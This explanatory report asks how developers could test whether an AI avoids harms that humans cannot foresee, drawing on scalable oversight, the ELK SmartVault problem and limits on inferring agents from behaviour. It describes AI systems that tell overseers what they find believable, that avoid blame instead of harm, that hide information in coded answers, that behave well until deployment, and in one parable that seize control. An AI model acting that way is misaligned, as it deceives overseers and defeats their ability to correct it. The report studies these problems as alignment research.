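# Testing whether an AI avoids harms that only a superhuman predictor could foresee

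## Harms that people cannot foresee, and why no label can settle them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly check whether a model behaves safely by comparing what it does with what people think it should have done. They show the model a situation and ask an overseer to judge its answer or action. The overseer can be one person, a team of reviewers, or a weaker model standing in for them. Each judgement is called a label. Developers train the model until its behaviour earns good labels, and they test it by counting how often its behaviour matches the labels.

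The arrangement works as long as the overseer can tell a harmful action from a harmless one. Informally, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been (more exact definitions exist, but they disagree on hard cases). Judging this requires prediction, because most consequences come later. A model that predicts better than people could foresee harms that no reviewer would think of. In this report, a harm is unforeseeable if no human overseer could predict it when the action is chosen, but a better predictor could. Developers would like to know whether a model avoids such harms, but they cannot find out with the usual test, because the people who would write the labels cannot foresee the harms either. This problem follows from the definition of an unforeseeable harm, so it remains whatever forecasting contests show about the accuracy of present models.

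Scalable oversight studies how to supervise models that outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues emphasized systems that may outperform people at the task itself. The overseer need not be human. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes smaller models and ensembles of imperfect evaluators among the weaker parties that might supervise a stronger one. The field has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

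### Two corrosion inhibitors

Water utilities add chemicals called corrosion inhibitors to keep metal from the pipes out of the drinking water. Suppose a city asks an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions) to choose between two inhibitors, A and B. They protect the pipes equally well, and B is a little cheaper. A panel of reviewers puts the chance of serious harm at 1% for each. The agent also estimates 1% for A, but it estimates 20% within ten years for B, because it predicts an interaction between alloys, water chemistry and bacteria that nobody on the panel could follow. The city counts serious harm as a $100 million loss.

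| | Inhibitor A | Inhibitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Price over ten years | $12 million | $10 million |
| Chance of serious harm, reviewers' estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of serious harm, agent's estimate | 1% | 20% |
| Price plus expected harm, reviewers' estimate | $13 million | $11 million |
| Price plus expected harm, agent's estimate | $13 million | $30 million |

Two policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, lead to different choices here. A harm-avoiding policy avoids what the agent itself predicts to be harmful, so it picks A. A disapproval-avoiding policy avoids only what the overseers would judge to be harmful, so it picks B and saves the city $2 million. Both minimise price + $100 million × *p*, but they use different estimates of *p*. Their choices differ only when the gap between the two estimates is large enough to reverse the ranking, which in this example happens if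 the agent's estimate for B is above 3%.

Both policies reject an inhibitor that the reviewers know is poisonous and accept one that the reviewers rightly think is harmless. The two policies act alike on every case that the reviewers can label correctly, so a developer could not tell from even a million such labels which one the agent follows. If the developer also asked the reviewers to label the water case, they would label B as the right answer and mark the harm-avoiding agent down for wasting money. Training on that label would push the agent towards the policy that ignores the harm.

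Adding reviewers would not help, because they would all miss the same thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight despite systematic human error among its research frontiers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but one of its arguments applies directly here. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper suggests that developers either train on easier tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over, or use scalable oversight to improve the overseer's judgement.

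The agent's information about B is of the sort that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls "inaccessible". He informally defines information as accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model that has learned to report checkable things also goes on to report it correctly, and as inaccessible otherwise. His example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say. Anyone can check its predictions by listening to Alice, but to predict well, the model may need some representation of what she is thinking, and nobody can check a statement about that. If trainers reward plausible statements about Alice's thoughts, the model may learn to produce whatever they would find most believable (later work calls one version of this a human simulator). Christiano was unsure whether long-range forecasts, such as the agent's 20%, count as accessible. A model that learns to predict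 tomorrow might or might not be able to predict next year, and nobody can wait ten years for the answer in the middle of a training run.

### Three questions in one

The claim that the agent avoids the harm from B combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. Does the agent predict the harm?
2. Does the prediction change its choice?
3. Does it change the choice because of the harm, and not because the agent expects disapproval?

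An agent that never arrived at the 20% could still pick A, by luck or because A came first in the list. Researchers can judge how well the agent predicts from its record as a forecaster and from anything they can read in its internal workings. Neither is enough to tell how it will act, because an excellent forecaster may not care about what it foresees.

To test whether the prediction affects the choice, an experimenter can keep the prices and the reviewers' opinions fixed, change a fact about the pipes so that the agent's estimate for B falls from 20% to 1%, and see whether the agent switches to B. If it still chooses A, the estimate did not affect the choice. The experimenter must know roughly what the agent's estimate is, but the estimate need not be right.

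The agent's reason is much harder to determine, because different reasons can lead to the same choice. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction by Haas and colleagues between producing acceptable outputs and producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Tests that measure only outputs face what Haas and colleagues call a facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it.

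Even when everyone can see a harm, it can be hard to tell why a model avoids it. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had language models drive tractors to harvest a crop in a farming game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or use extra fuel to go round. Six reasoning models played under two sets of instructions, only one of which listed the driver's morality among the things scored. Five of the six drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met when morality was listed, but all six drove over more than 84% when it was not. The models may have spared animals to score well, or the mention of morality may have reminded them that consequences matter. Brazilek and colleagues say the models' written reasoning is consistent with both explanations.

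In the water case, the reviewers do not disapprove of B, so an agent that rejects B cannot be avoiding their present disapproval, but it could be avoiding their future disapproval. If B starts to poison people in year eight, residents will want to know who chose it, so an agent that cares only about eventual blame would also pick A. A case can fully separate avoiding harm from avoiding blame only if nobody will ever find out about the harm.

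### What people can learn afterwards

Unforeseeable harms differ in how hard they are to detect. Some become visible later, while others stay hidden until someone points them out, after which an expert or a simulation could confirm them, and some never become visible.

*Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) describes how the water utility in Washington, DC, switched its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, which caused lead to leach from the plumbing. Residents drank the contaminated water from 2001 to 2004, and more than 4,000 of the homes tested exceeded 15 parts per billion, the level at which a utility must act. The rise was small at first, and according to *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004*, nobody recognized it as a sign of worse to come. At the peak, a tenth of the sampled homes had around 59 parts per billion or more. A forecaster who had warned against the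 switch would have had to wait years to be proved right, and bad measurement could have made the wait longer. Renner reports that, according to an independent investigation, the utility left five high samples out of its figures and flushed some taps before sampling them. Early studies of children's blood also missed damage that a later study found.

A late outcome is a weak label in any case. Suppose the city installs B, and an observer initially thinks the agent's 20% estimate of serious harm and the reviewers' 1% are equally likely to be right. If serious harm follows, the observer should put about 95% on the agent having been right. If ten years pass without harm, that probability falls only from 50% to about 45%, because the agent also gave an 80% chance of no harm. It would take 14 or 15 similar cities, all unharmed, to bring the odds against the agent to twenty to one. *Sensitivity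 to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, since the outcome also depends on how the uncertainty resolves.

The difficulty with harms that an expert could confirm is knowing where to look. Regulators judge corrosion inhibitors mainly by the lead and copper that end up in the water. In *Impact of corrosion inhibitors on antibiotic resistance, metal resistance, and microbial communities*, Kimbell, LaMartina and colleagues (2023) instead dosed bottles of Lake Michigan water with different inhibitors and counted the bacteria that survived antibiotics. In one set of bottles, three days of zinc orthophosphate at a normal dose raised the number of bacteria resistant to ciprofloxacin, and the number resistant to vancomycin, about twelvefold. Sodium silicate caused no such increase at a normal dose, but did at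 ten times that dose. Kimbell and colleagues acknowledge that bottles of lake water differ from a city's pipes, but if an agent had named this risk, a laboratory could have partly checked it within a week. *Impacts of orthophosphate–polyphosphate blends on the dissolution and transformation of lead* describes another harm that chemists can test for. Polyphosphate, which utilities use against discoloured water, also increases the release of lead.

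Where no laboratory test is practical, a simulation might show overseers what they failed to foresee. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. When they tested both on 200 people, shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally straight after the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once the shoppers learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and the regret rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. Immediate approval can therefore be a poor guide to benefit even in a matter as simple as buying a television, and seeing the consequences can make approval more accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even if they come from the AI's own model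 of the world, because the chatbot's answers cannot influence those outcomes, which removes the incentive to flatter. But the method does less for the water case, because a reviewer who watches a simulation of B going wrong still has only the model's forecast to rely on.

The remaining harms are too slow or too thinly spread for anyone to pick out. This is partly a problem of sample size, which *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (2003) reviews for radiation. If the extra risk is proportional to the dose, each tenfold cut in dose multiplies the necessary sample by about a hundred, so a study that needs 500 people to measure the effect of 1,000 millisieverts needs 50,000 at 100 millisieverts and about 5 million at 10. Such small effects can still matter. Holtcamp (2012) explains in *Brain Tax* that an effect that is "clinically insignificant" in one child can add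 up to a substantial burden across a population. Physicians had recognised overt lead poisoning for centuries, but the first convincing evidence that relatively low exposures reduce IQ came in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of the living US population by about 824 million points in total.

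The lead effect can serve as an example only because researchers eventually found it. Nobody can document a harm that was never discovered, so the known cases understate the problem. If B lowered the IQ of each child in the city by a fraction of a point, the agent might predict this correctly without any later study ever confirming it.

### The outcome of an avoided harm

All this assumes that somebody installs B. If the agent does what developers hope, it installs A, and the ten years with B never happen. A harm is a difference between two courses of events, and only one of them actually happens in the city.

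Statisticians call a milder form of this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have fled or committed another crime. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds the same problem in loans, school admissions and medical tests. Bail has a partial remedy, because judges release similar defendants and can see what they do. Other cities might use B too, but the agent's warning rested on details of this city's water that nobody else could follow, and the more a forecast depends on such details, the harder it is to say which cities are similar. Meanwhile, the city has paid an extra $2 million and nothing has gone wrong, which people tend to read as proof that the precaution was unnecessary.

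A model can compile a spotless record of avoided harms by avoiding everything. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, warns that a model may look safe because it reliably refuses harmful actions and still fail when it has to weigh one harm against another. Testers can catch blanket caution by including options that they know to be harmless. The tractor game included hay bales for this purpose, and a driver could flatten them without penalty. When morality was among the things scored, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and 70% of the bales. GPT-5.6 Sol drove over 0.9% of the animals and only 1% of the bales, so its avoidance of animals is little evidence that it was sparing animals in particular.

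An agent that rejected every corrosion inhibitor would fail such a check, and the pipes would corrode. The check is less useful against an agent that judges familiar chemicals sensibly but reports a 20% risk for any new one. To expose that agent, a tester would need a new chemical known to cause no harm, including harm that no person can foresee.

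## Theory: what a model knows and what it reports

If the agent already predicts what inhibitor B will do to the city's water, a tester could ask it whether anyone will get hurt. A tester who could trust the answer would not need a harmless new chemical or a ten-year wait for the outcome. But, as with statements about Alice's thoughts, the answer might only be what people would find believable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets this out as a research problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make predictions but does not necessarily report. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting the model to report that information when people cannot check the answer.

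### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs it. The AI considers many plans, and for each one a trained model called the predictor forecasts what the building's camera will show. The AI carries out the plan whose forecast footage people would rate highest.

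People can rate footage even when they cannot follow the plan behind it. If the footage ends with the diamond still on its pedestal, the plan looks good. But a plan can also produce that footage by letting a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or by putting a picture in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the trick in some way, or it could not forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is gone. The owner could add more cameras, but the security system could then find plans that fool those too, and the owner would have to keep adding more.

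Alternatively, developers can give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, and its plans are simple enough that people can follow them and see when it tampers with a camera. The reporter learns to match people's answers, and the developers hope it will still give true answers when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

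### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor uses the footage so far and a plan to infer probable values for all its variables, including the future footage.

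One possible reporter, the direct translator, infers the person's variables from the predictor's. To report the diamond's location, it searches the points in space for the one that holds the diamond. Another, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the footage to infer what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Label for "Is the diamond in the vault?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
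|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect copy | Yes | No | Yes |

The easy training cases all resemble the first two rows, so both reporters answer them all correctly. Training adjusts a network to reduce its error on the labels, and that error is zero for both reporters. Which reporter the developers get depends on what kind of solution the training procedure tends to find, and nobody has proved that it will be the direct translator.

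Any systematic human error favours the human simulator over the direct translator. The direct translator answers *T*(*z*), where *z* is what the predictor has inferred about the room. The human simulator answers *H*(*x*), where *x* is the plan and the footage, and *H* is the way a person reasons from them. The people who write the labels also reason from *x*, so every label is *H*(*x*) too. The human simulator therefore never disagrees with a label, while the direct translator disagrees whenever the predictor is right and the person is wrong. If reviewers label a million cases and the same trick fools them in 1,000, the direct translator gets 1,000 answers marked wrong and the human simulator gets none. Random errors matter less because neither reporter can predict them.

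Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing the effect of bad labels. Trainers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, have another AI point out how people might be mistaken, or recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. They consider the tie under perfect labels a more fundamental obstacle. But bad labels also look like a serious problem when the harms are unforeseeable. Reviewers who cannot foresee a harm may be confident that there is none, so a rule that keeps only confident labels would keep their mistake. An AI critic could raise the doubt, but the developers would have to know that it volunteers what it foresees.

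### Asking about harm

Suppose overseers ask, "Will this hurt anyone?" A direct translator gives the predictor's own forecast, while a human simulator gives the answer the overseers would reach themselves. For a harm the overseers can't foresee, that answer is "no" by definition. A "no" is therefore evidence about such harms only to the extent that it comes from a direct translator.

For example, suppose that 5% of the plans that pass human review contain a harm that humans could not foresee but the predictor does, and that the developers think they are equally likely to have either reporter. Hearing "no" should lower their estimate of the risk from 5% to about 2.6%. If they knew they had a human simulator, their estimate would stay at 5%, and rephrasing the question would not change it. A "yes" about a plan that reviewers think is harmless is more informative, since a human simulator would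 not give that answer, though other bad reporters might.

People could detect some harms without a reporter. In the vault example, they judge the forecast rather than the plan, so if the predictor also forecast hospital admissions, they might see admissions rise in year eight. They would need the reporter for harms that leave no trace in the forecasts they see, or whose traces somebody has covered up.

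Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. In one of their examples, people believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu while the AI knows about viruses, but the reporter does not have to explain viruses. The water case still falls within this limit, because residents know what it means to fall ill even if they could never follow the chemistry. But Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people have no way of asking about, so even a complete solution to their problem could miss a harm for which people lack the concept.

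### Reporting a harm and being averse to it

Suppose the developers have solved ELK and know that they have a direct translator. They ask the agent about inhibitor B, and it truthfully reports a 20% chance of serious harm. It could still order B because B is cheaper. From honest reporting, the developers would learn whether the agent predicts the harm, but not whether the prediction changes its choice, or why.

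The opposite mismatch is also possible. An agent might reject B because it foresees the harm, while its reporter, a human simulator, labels B safe. A tester who looked only at the reports would miss the agent's aversion to the harm.

In the SmartVault, the aversion to harm comes from people, who read the reporter's answers and reject plans that would lose the diamond. This works as long as somebody asks before each plan is carried out. To get an AI that avoids harm without being asked, developers would have to use the answers in training. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Cakey, an AI that learns to bake from people who score its cakes out of 10. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to give it tens forever. With a solution to ELK, people could use Cakey's knowledge of the world to see what such a future really contains, score it badly, and train a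 new AI on the scores.

This would make the harm-avoiding and disapproval-avoiding policies more alike, because overseers who hear about a harm can disapprove of it. The policies would still differ wherever the AI expected nobody to ask. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the new AI might behave well throughout training and then cause a catastrophe in use, for instance because it was only behaving well to get deployed. They hope, but do not show, that a solution to ELK would help with this as well, since both problems call for a way to prefer one policy over another that scores equally well.

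### Relying on future people

Overseers who get honest answers must still decide how bad an outcome is, and they may not understand it well enough to judge. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues discuss how overseers could leave the judgement to people who come later. The overseer considers possible versions of themselves a day from now, one for each plan the AI is considering, and uses the reporter to check that these future selves are fed, unhurt and what they appear to be. The overseer picks the one they would most trust to decide. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, and so on down a long chain. It then takes the action that the last person would like best.

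If the procedure worked, an overseer today could reject a plan because of a harm that only a wiser successor would recognize. The AI would not have to predict the successor's opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues think it may be enough for the AI to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and leave the hard decisions until those people have made up their minds.

But somebody might manipulate the people in the chain. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer has decided to devote their life to making paperclips and is delighted with the result. A reporter of the limited kind would not flag this, because the viewer's change of mind contains nothing that a person today would recognize as wrong. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many futures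 that look equally good now. In most of them, the viewer saw a different advertisement and thinks the paperclips are a bad outcome, so the future in which the viewer is delighted stands out. They also want people to judge futures other than their own, so that the AI gains nothing by making a future's inhabitants easy to please. Both safeguards require the AI to say what would have happened in other circumstances, and it is unclear whether developers could get such answers from it.

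The case of an altered atmosphere poses a problem for comparing futures. People are adapted to a certain composition and pressure of air. Suppose that slightly different air causes no obvious trouble but gradually impairs their minds, so slowly that an outside observer cannot tell that anything is wrong. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, people go mad in most of them. In a comparison of these futures, the opinions of the mad would therefore look like the normal result of reflection, and those of the sane like the exception. Waiting for the outcome would not help either, because the people judging it afterward would be impaired by the same air.

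Christiano and colleagues suggest favouring the conditions most like those people are adapted to, which an AI could do without knowing why other air is bad for them. They regard the case as a general danger of fast technological change rather than a problem with alignment as such. But their remedy is a form of caution about new things. An AI that follows it will leave the air alone whether or not it foresees the damage, so its restraint would not be evidence of harm aversion.

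### Attempts to break the tie

ARC tests ideas for solving ELK by playing a game on paper. One player, the builder, proposes a way to train the reporter. The other, the breaker, describes a possible situation in which this training would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands, even though the model knows the answer is wrong. The builder must then propose a new method, unless they can argue that the situation makes no sense. ARC's goal is to find a method for which no one can describe such a situation.

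One idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the reviewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the reviewers, and then records what happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the reviewers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing. A reporter that imitates the reviewers gets the answer wrong. The breaker then proposes a reporter that reasons like a person who has checked all 100. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it misses an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

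The same limit applies to testing for harm aversion. A tester can hide a known harm from a panel of reviewers and see whether the agent reports it. Researchers have since used similar logic in experiments on sensor tampering. An agent that reports the harm is not just imitating the panel, but it could still be imitating the best-informed human expert, who would miss a harm that no human could foresee.

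Replacing the expert with ever better judges does not remove the difficulty. Several entrants to a competition that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022 suggested training a reporter on the answers of a series of increasingly careful judges, *H*(1), *H*(2), …, *H*(*N*), in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample. The reporter might learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than *H*(*N*), and some tricks may still fool that judge.

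Another approach leaves the labels alone and penalizes reporters that need a lot of computation. To answer even a simple question, a human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole chain of reasoning, while a direct translator might only need to look up a few variables. The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. Simulating a person takes the same amount of computation as before, but the translator may have to look up more and more variables. With 10<sup>13</sup> variables, the total computation can be large even if each look-up takes very little.

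Penalizing long programs instead of slow ones has a similar problem, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people who see only how many cells are alive in each large block and who think in terms of moving objects. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the translator is the longer program and is penalized more. Penalizing slowness seems more promising than penalizing length, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some cleverly chosen training set would make the translator faster than the human simulator.

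The competition brought in 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Some entrants considered two situations that produce identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer to both, while a direct translator gives different ones, so the entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC replied that a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage, and answer as if it were real. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state but would not reveal what had happened.

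In the water case, if reviewers think that about 1% of new inhibitors are harmful, such a reporter would warn about roughly 1% of them, regardless of which ones are harmful according to the predictor. A few surprising warnings therefore don't show that a reporter is a direct translator. Its warnings would have to match the harms, and nobody can check that for harms that are never discovered.

Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied. They proposed rewarding the reporter if a second AI could use its answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use this way. But the reporter and the second AI could develop a code that hides useful information in answers to questions that people cannot settle. These answers would look plausible and help the second AI, but they could be false. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes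 for versions of the proposal that ruled out the simplest codes, because defeating those versions required an extra pessimistic assumption.

### Do the counterexamples describe real networks?

Trained networks are not tidy Bayes nets, and the breaker can invent any situation that suits the argument, so a method that fails in an invented case might still work on every model that anyone actually builds. The simplest training strategy might also work, since a predictor already has to understand a situation to forecast it, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions.

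Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model would be messier, mixing rules of thumb with other kinds of reasoning. But they think it would probably still do something like inference in a Bayes net some of the time, and they doubt that the mess would make honesty easier to train. It would also be strange if a method worked on complicated networks but failed on a simple one for which everyone can describe an honest reporter. They study the worst case mainly because they fear that methods that work on today's models will fail soon after models surpass their overseers, with little warning and no time to find replacements.

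The counterexamples are a good reason to look for a method that always works, but they do not show how often ordinary training goes wrong. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a late 2022 follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes small test problems, such as a grid with a diamond, two cameras and a robber. ARC sees very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in these problems, so simple training should work. The counterexamples do show that developers cannot tell which reporter they have just from how well it fits the labels. Experiments are needed to find out how likely each reporter is in practice. Some of these use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to read what a model takes to be true from its internal activations.

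### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has neither solved ELK in the worst case nor shown that it is impossible. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By the end of 2022, ARC was trying to avoid relying on the reporter, using a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. It proposed finding an explanation of why the camera normally shows the diamond, and then checking whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same object. If a thief swaps in a copy, the picture stays the same for a different reason, and the check should detect this.

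However, an unusual reason is not necessarily a harmful one. A safe new inhibitor that protects pipes by unfamiliar chemistry would also count as an anomaly. Detecting anomalies has also proved difficult. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested several detectors and found that some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

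The method now has a low priority at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, says that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC mainly works on estimating how a network behaves by analysing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without relying on samples of its behaviour. For one simple type of network, ARC has a method that, on average over possible settings of the weights, estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so testers who only sampled its ordinary behaviour would see nothing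 wrong.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI reaches that level.

An estimate of how often a model causes catastrophes depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated. This could cover harms that nobody foresaw, provided investigators would recognize them afterwards. He concedes that it would miss a takeover that even an investigation would not reveal. It would miss the altered atmosphere for the same reason. To cover such cases, he says, ARC would need a way to refer to the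 causes of what people observe, not just to the observations, which is the SmartVault problem again. ARC has not spent much time on this recently. Its researcher in the Alignment Research Center article likewise calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. That part includes the technical problem of rewarding a model for making the world better rather than for making its user think it has.

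## Theory: what behaviour and other indirect evidence can prove

Developers who cannot trust a model's reports could study its choices instead. After watching an agent pick corrosion inhibitors for thousands of cities, they might be able to predict what it will pick in a city unlike any of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can conclude from such choices.

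### Predicting choices in new conditions

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. The agent can use this model to work out what would follow if somebody changed one of the variables. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. In its training conditions, the agent correctly predicts the effects of every action, which Bellot and colleagues call being grounded. The observer has unlimited data on what each action leads to in those conditions, but cannot see the causal model.

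*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the assumption that the agent has an internal model. It proves that any agent able to generalize to goal-directed tasks with many steps must have learned a predictive model. The other assumptions mostly give the observer more data and a more predictable agent than a real tester would have, so a real tester can conclude less.

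In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Then patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only 40% of them had before. According to one causal model that fits all the earlier data, treatment 1 will now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. According to another that fits the data equally well, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer does not know which model the AI has, so cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

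The uncertainty comes from the 60% of patients whose blood pressure used to be different. Nobody has seen how they respond at the new level, so the data allow anything from complete failure to complete success. Let *q* be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and *u* an action's average utility in those cases. If the agent has no other information about the case, the utility it expects from the action once somebody imposes the condition lies between

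*qu* and *qu* + (1 − *q*).

The range is 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. An observer can rule out an action only if some alternative's lowest value is above that action's highest value. These ranges overlap, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the ranges overlap, each choice follows from some causal model that fits the data, so more data of the same kind would not help.

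By the same formula, past choices would reveal little in the water case. Ignoring price, let utility be 1 if no serious harm follows and 0 if it does. Suppose that in cities with the troublesome mix of alloys, water chemistry and bacteria, *u* is 0.99 for inhibitor A and 0.80 for inhibitor B. If somebody creates that mix in a new city, the observer can rule out the agent choosing B only if 0.99*q* is greater than 0.80*q* + 1 − *q*. This requires *q* to be above 84%, so at least that share of the training cities must already have had the mix. For a mix that the agent has hardly ever met, *q* is close to 0, the range for each inhibitor runs from almost 0 to almost 1, and the observer can rule out neither.

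If the agent has also trained in environments where an experimenter changed some of the relevant conditions, the observer can combine the results to narrow the ranges. Knowing that certain variables do not share a hidden cause also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about the world has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any action.

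The observer must also know what the agent is trying to achieve. In the medical example, if the AI pursues the doctors' measure of health, the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 can be as low as −0.4. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a good result, the difference can be as low as −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors' measure, the difference can be as low as −1, the lowest value any data could give.

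Developers who want to know whether an agent is avoiding harm or avoiding disapproval are unsure how the two goals are related. They know that the goals agree in every training case that reviewers label correctly, but they can infer little from this about a condition that those cases hardly covered.

### Causal and counterfactual harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can infer about how harmful an agent believes its actions to be. They give two definitions of harm. For the water case, let *Y*(A) be 1 if the city would escape serious harm with inhibitor A and 0 otherwise, and define *Y*(B) the same way for inhibitor B.

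The counterfactual harm of B relative to A is the expected value of max(0, *Y*(A) − *Y*(B)). This is the probability that the city would suffer serious harm with B but not with A. The definition builds on *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which compares each action with a default action.

The causal harm of B is the probability that *Y*(B) = 0, given that the city installed A and *Y*(A) = 1. This is the share of cases in which B would have done serious harm, among those where the city chose A and nothing went wrong.

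The agent's estimates of 1% for A and 20% for B do not determine counterfactual harm or causal harm exactly, because they don't show whether the two inhibitors would fail in the same circumstances. B makes the difference in 19% of cases if it would fail whenever A does, and in 20% if the two would never fail together. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the general bounds. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the chances of serious harm with each inhibitor, counterfactual harm is at least max(0, *p*(B) − *p*(A)) and at most the smaller of *p*(B) and 1 − *p*(A). Dividing both limits by 1 − *p*(A) gives the bounds for causal harm, provided that no hidden factor affects both the choice of inhibitor and the outcome.

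| | Agent's estimates | Reviewers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm with A | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of serious harm with B | 20% | 1% |
| Counterfactual harm of B relative to A | 19–20% | 0–1% |
| Causal harm of B relative to A | 19.2–20.2% | 0–1% |

The bounds on counterfactual harm published by Bellot and colleagues do not follow from their definition. Under these bounds, the counterfactual harm of B would be 79–80%, although B does serious harm only 20% of the time. That is the range for the probability that both inhibitors would be safe.

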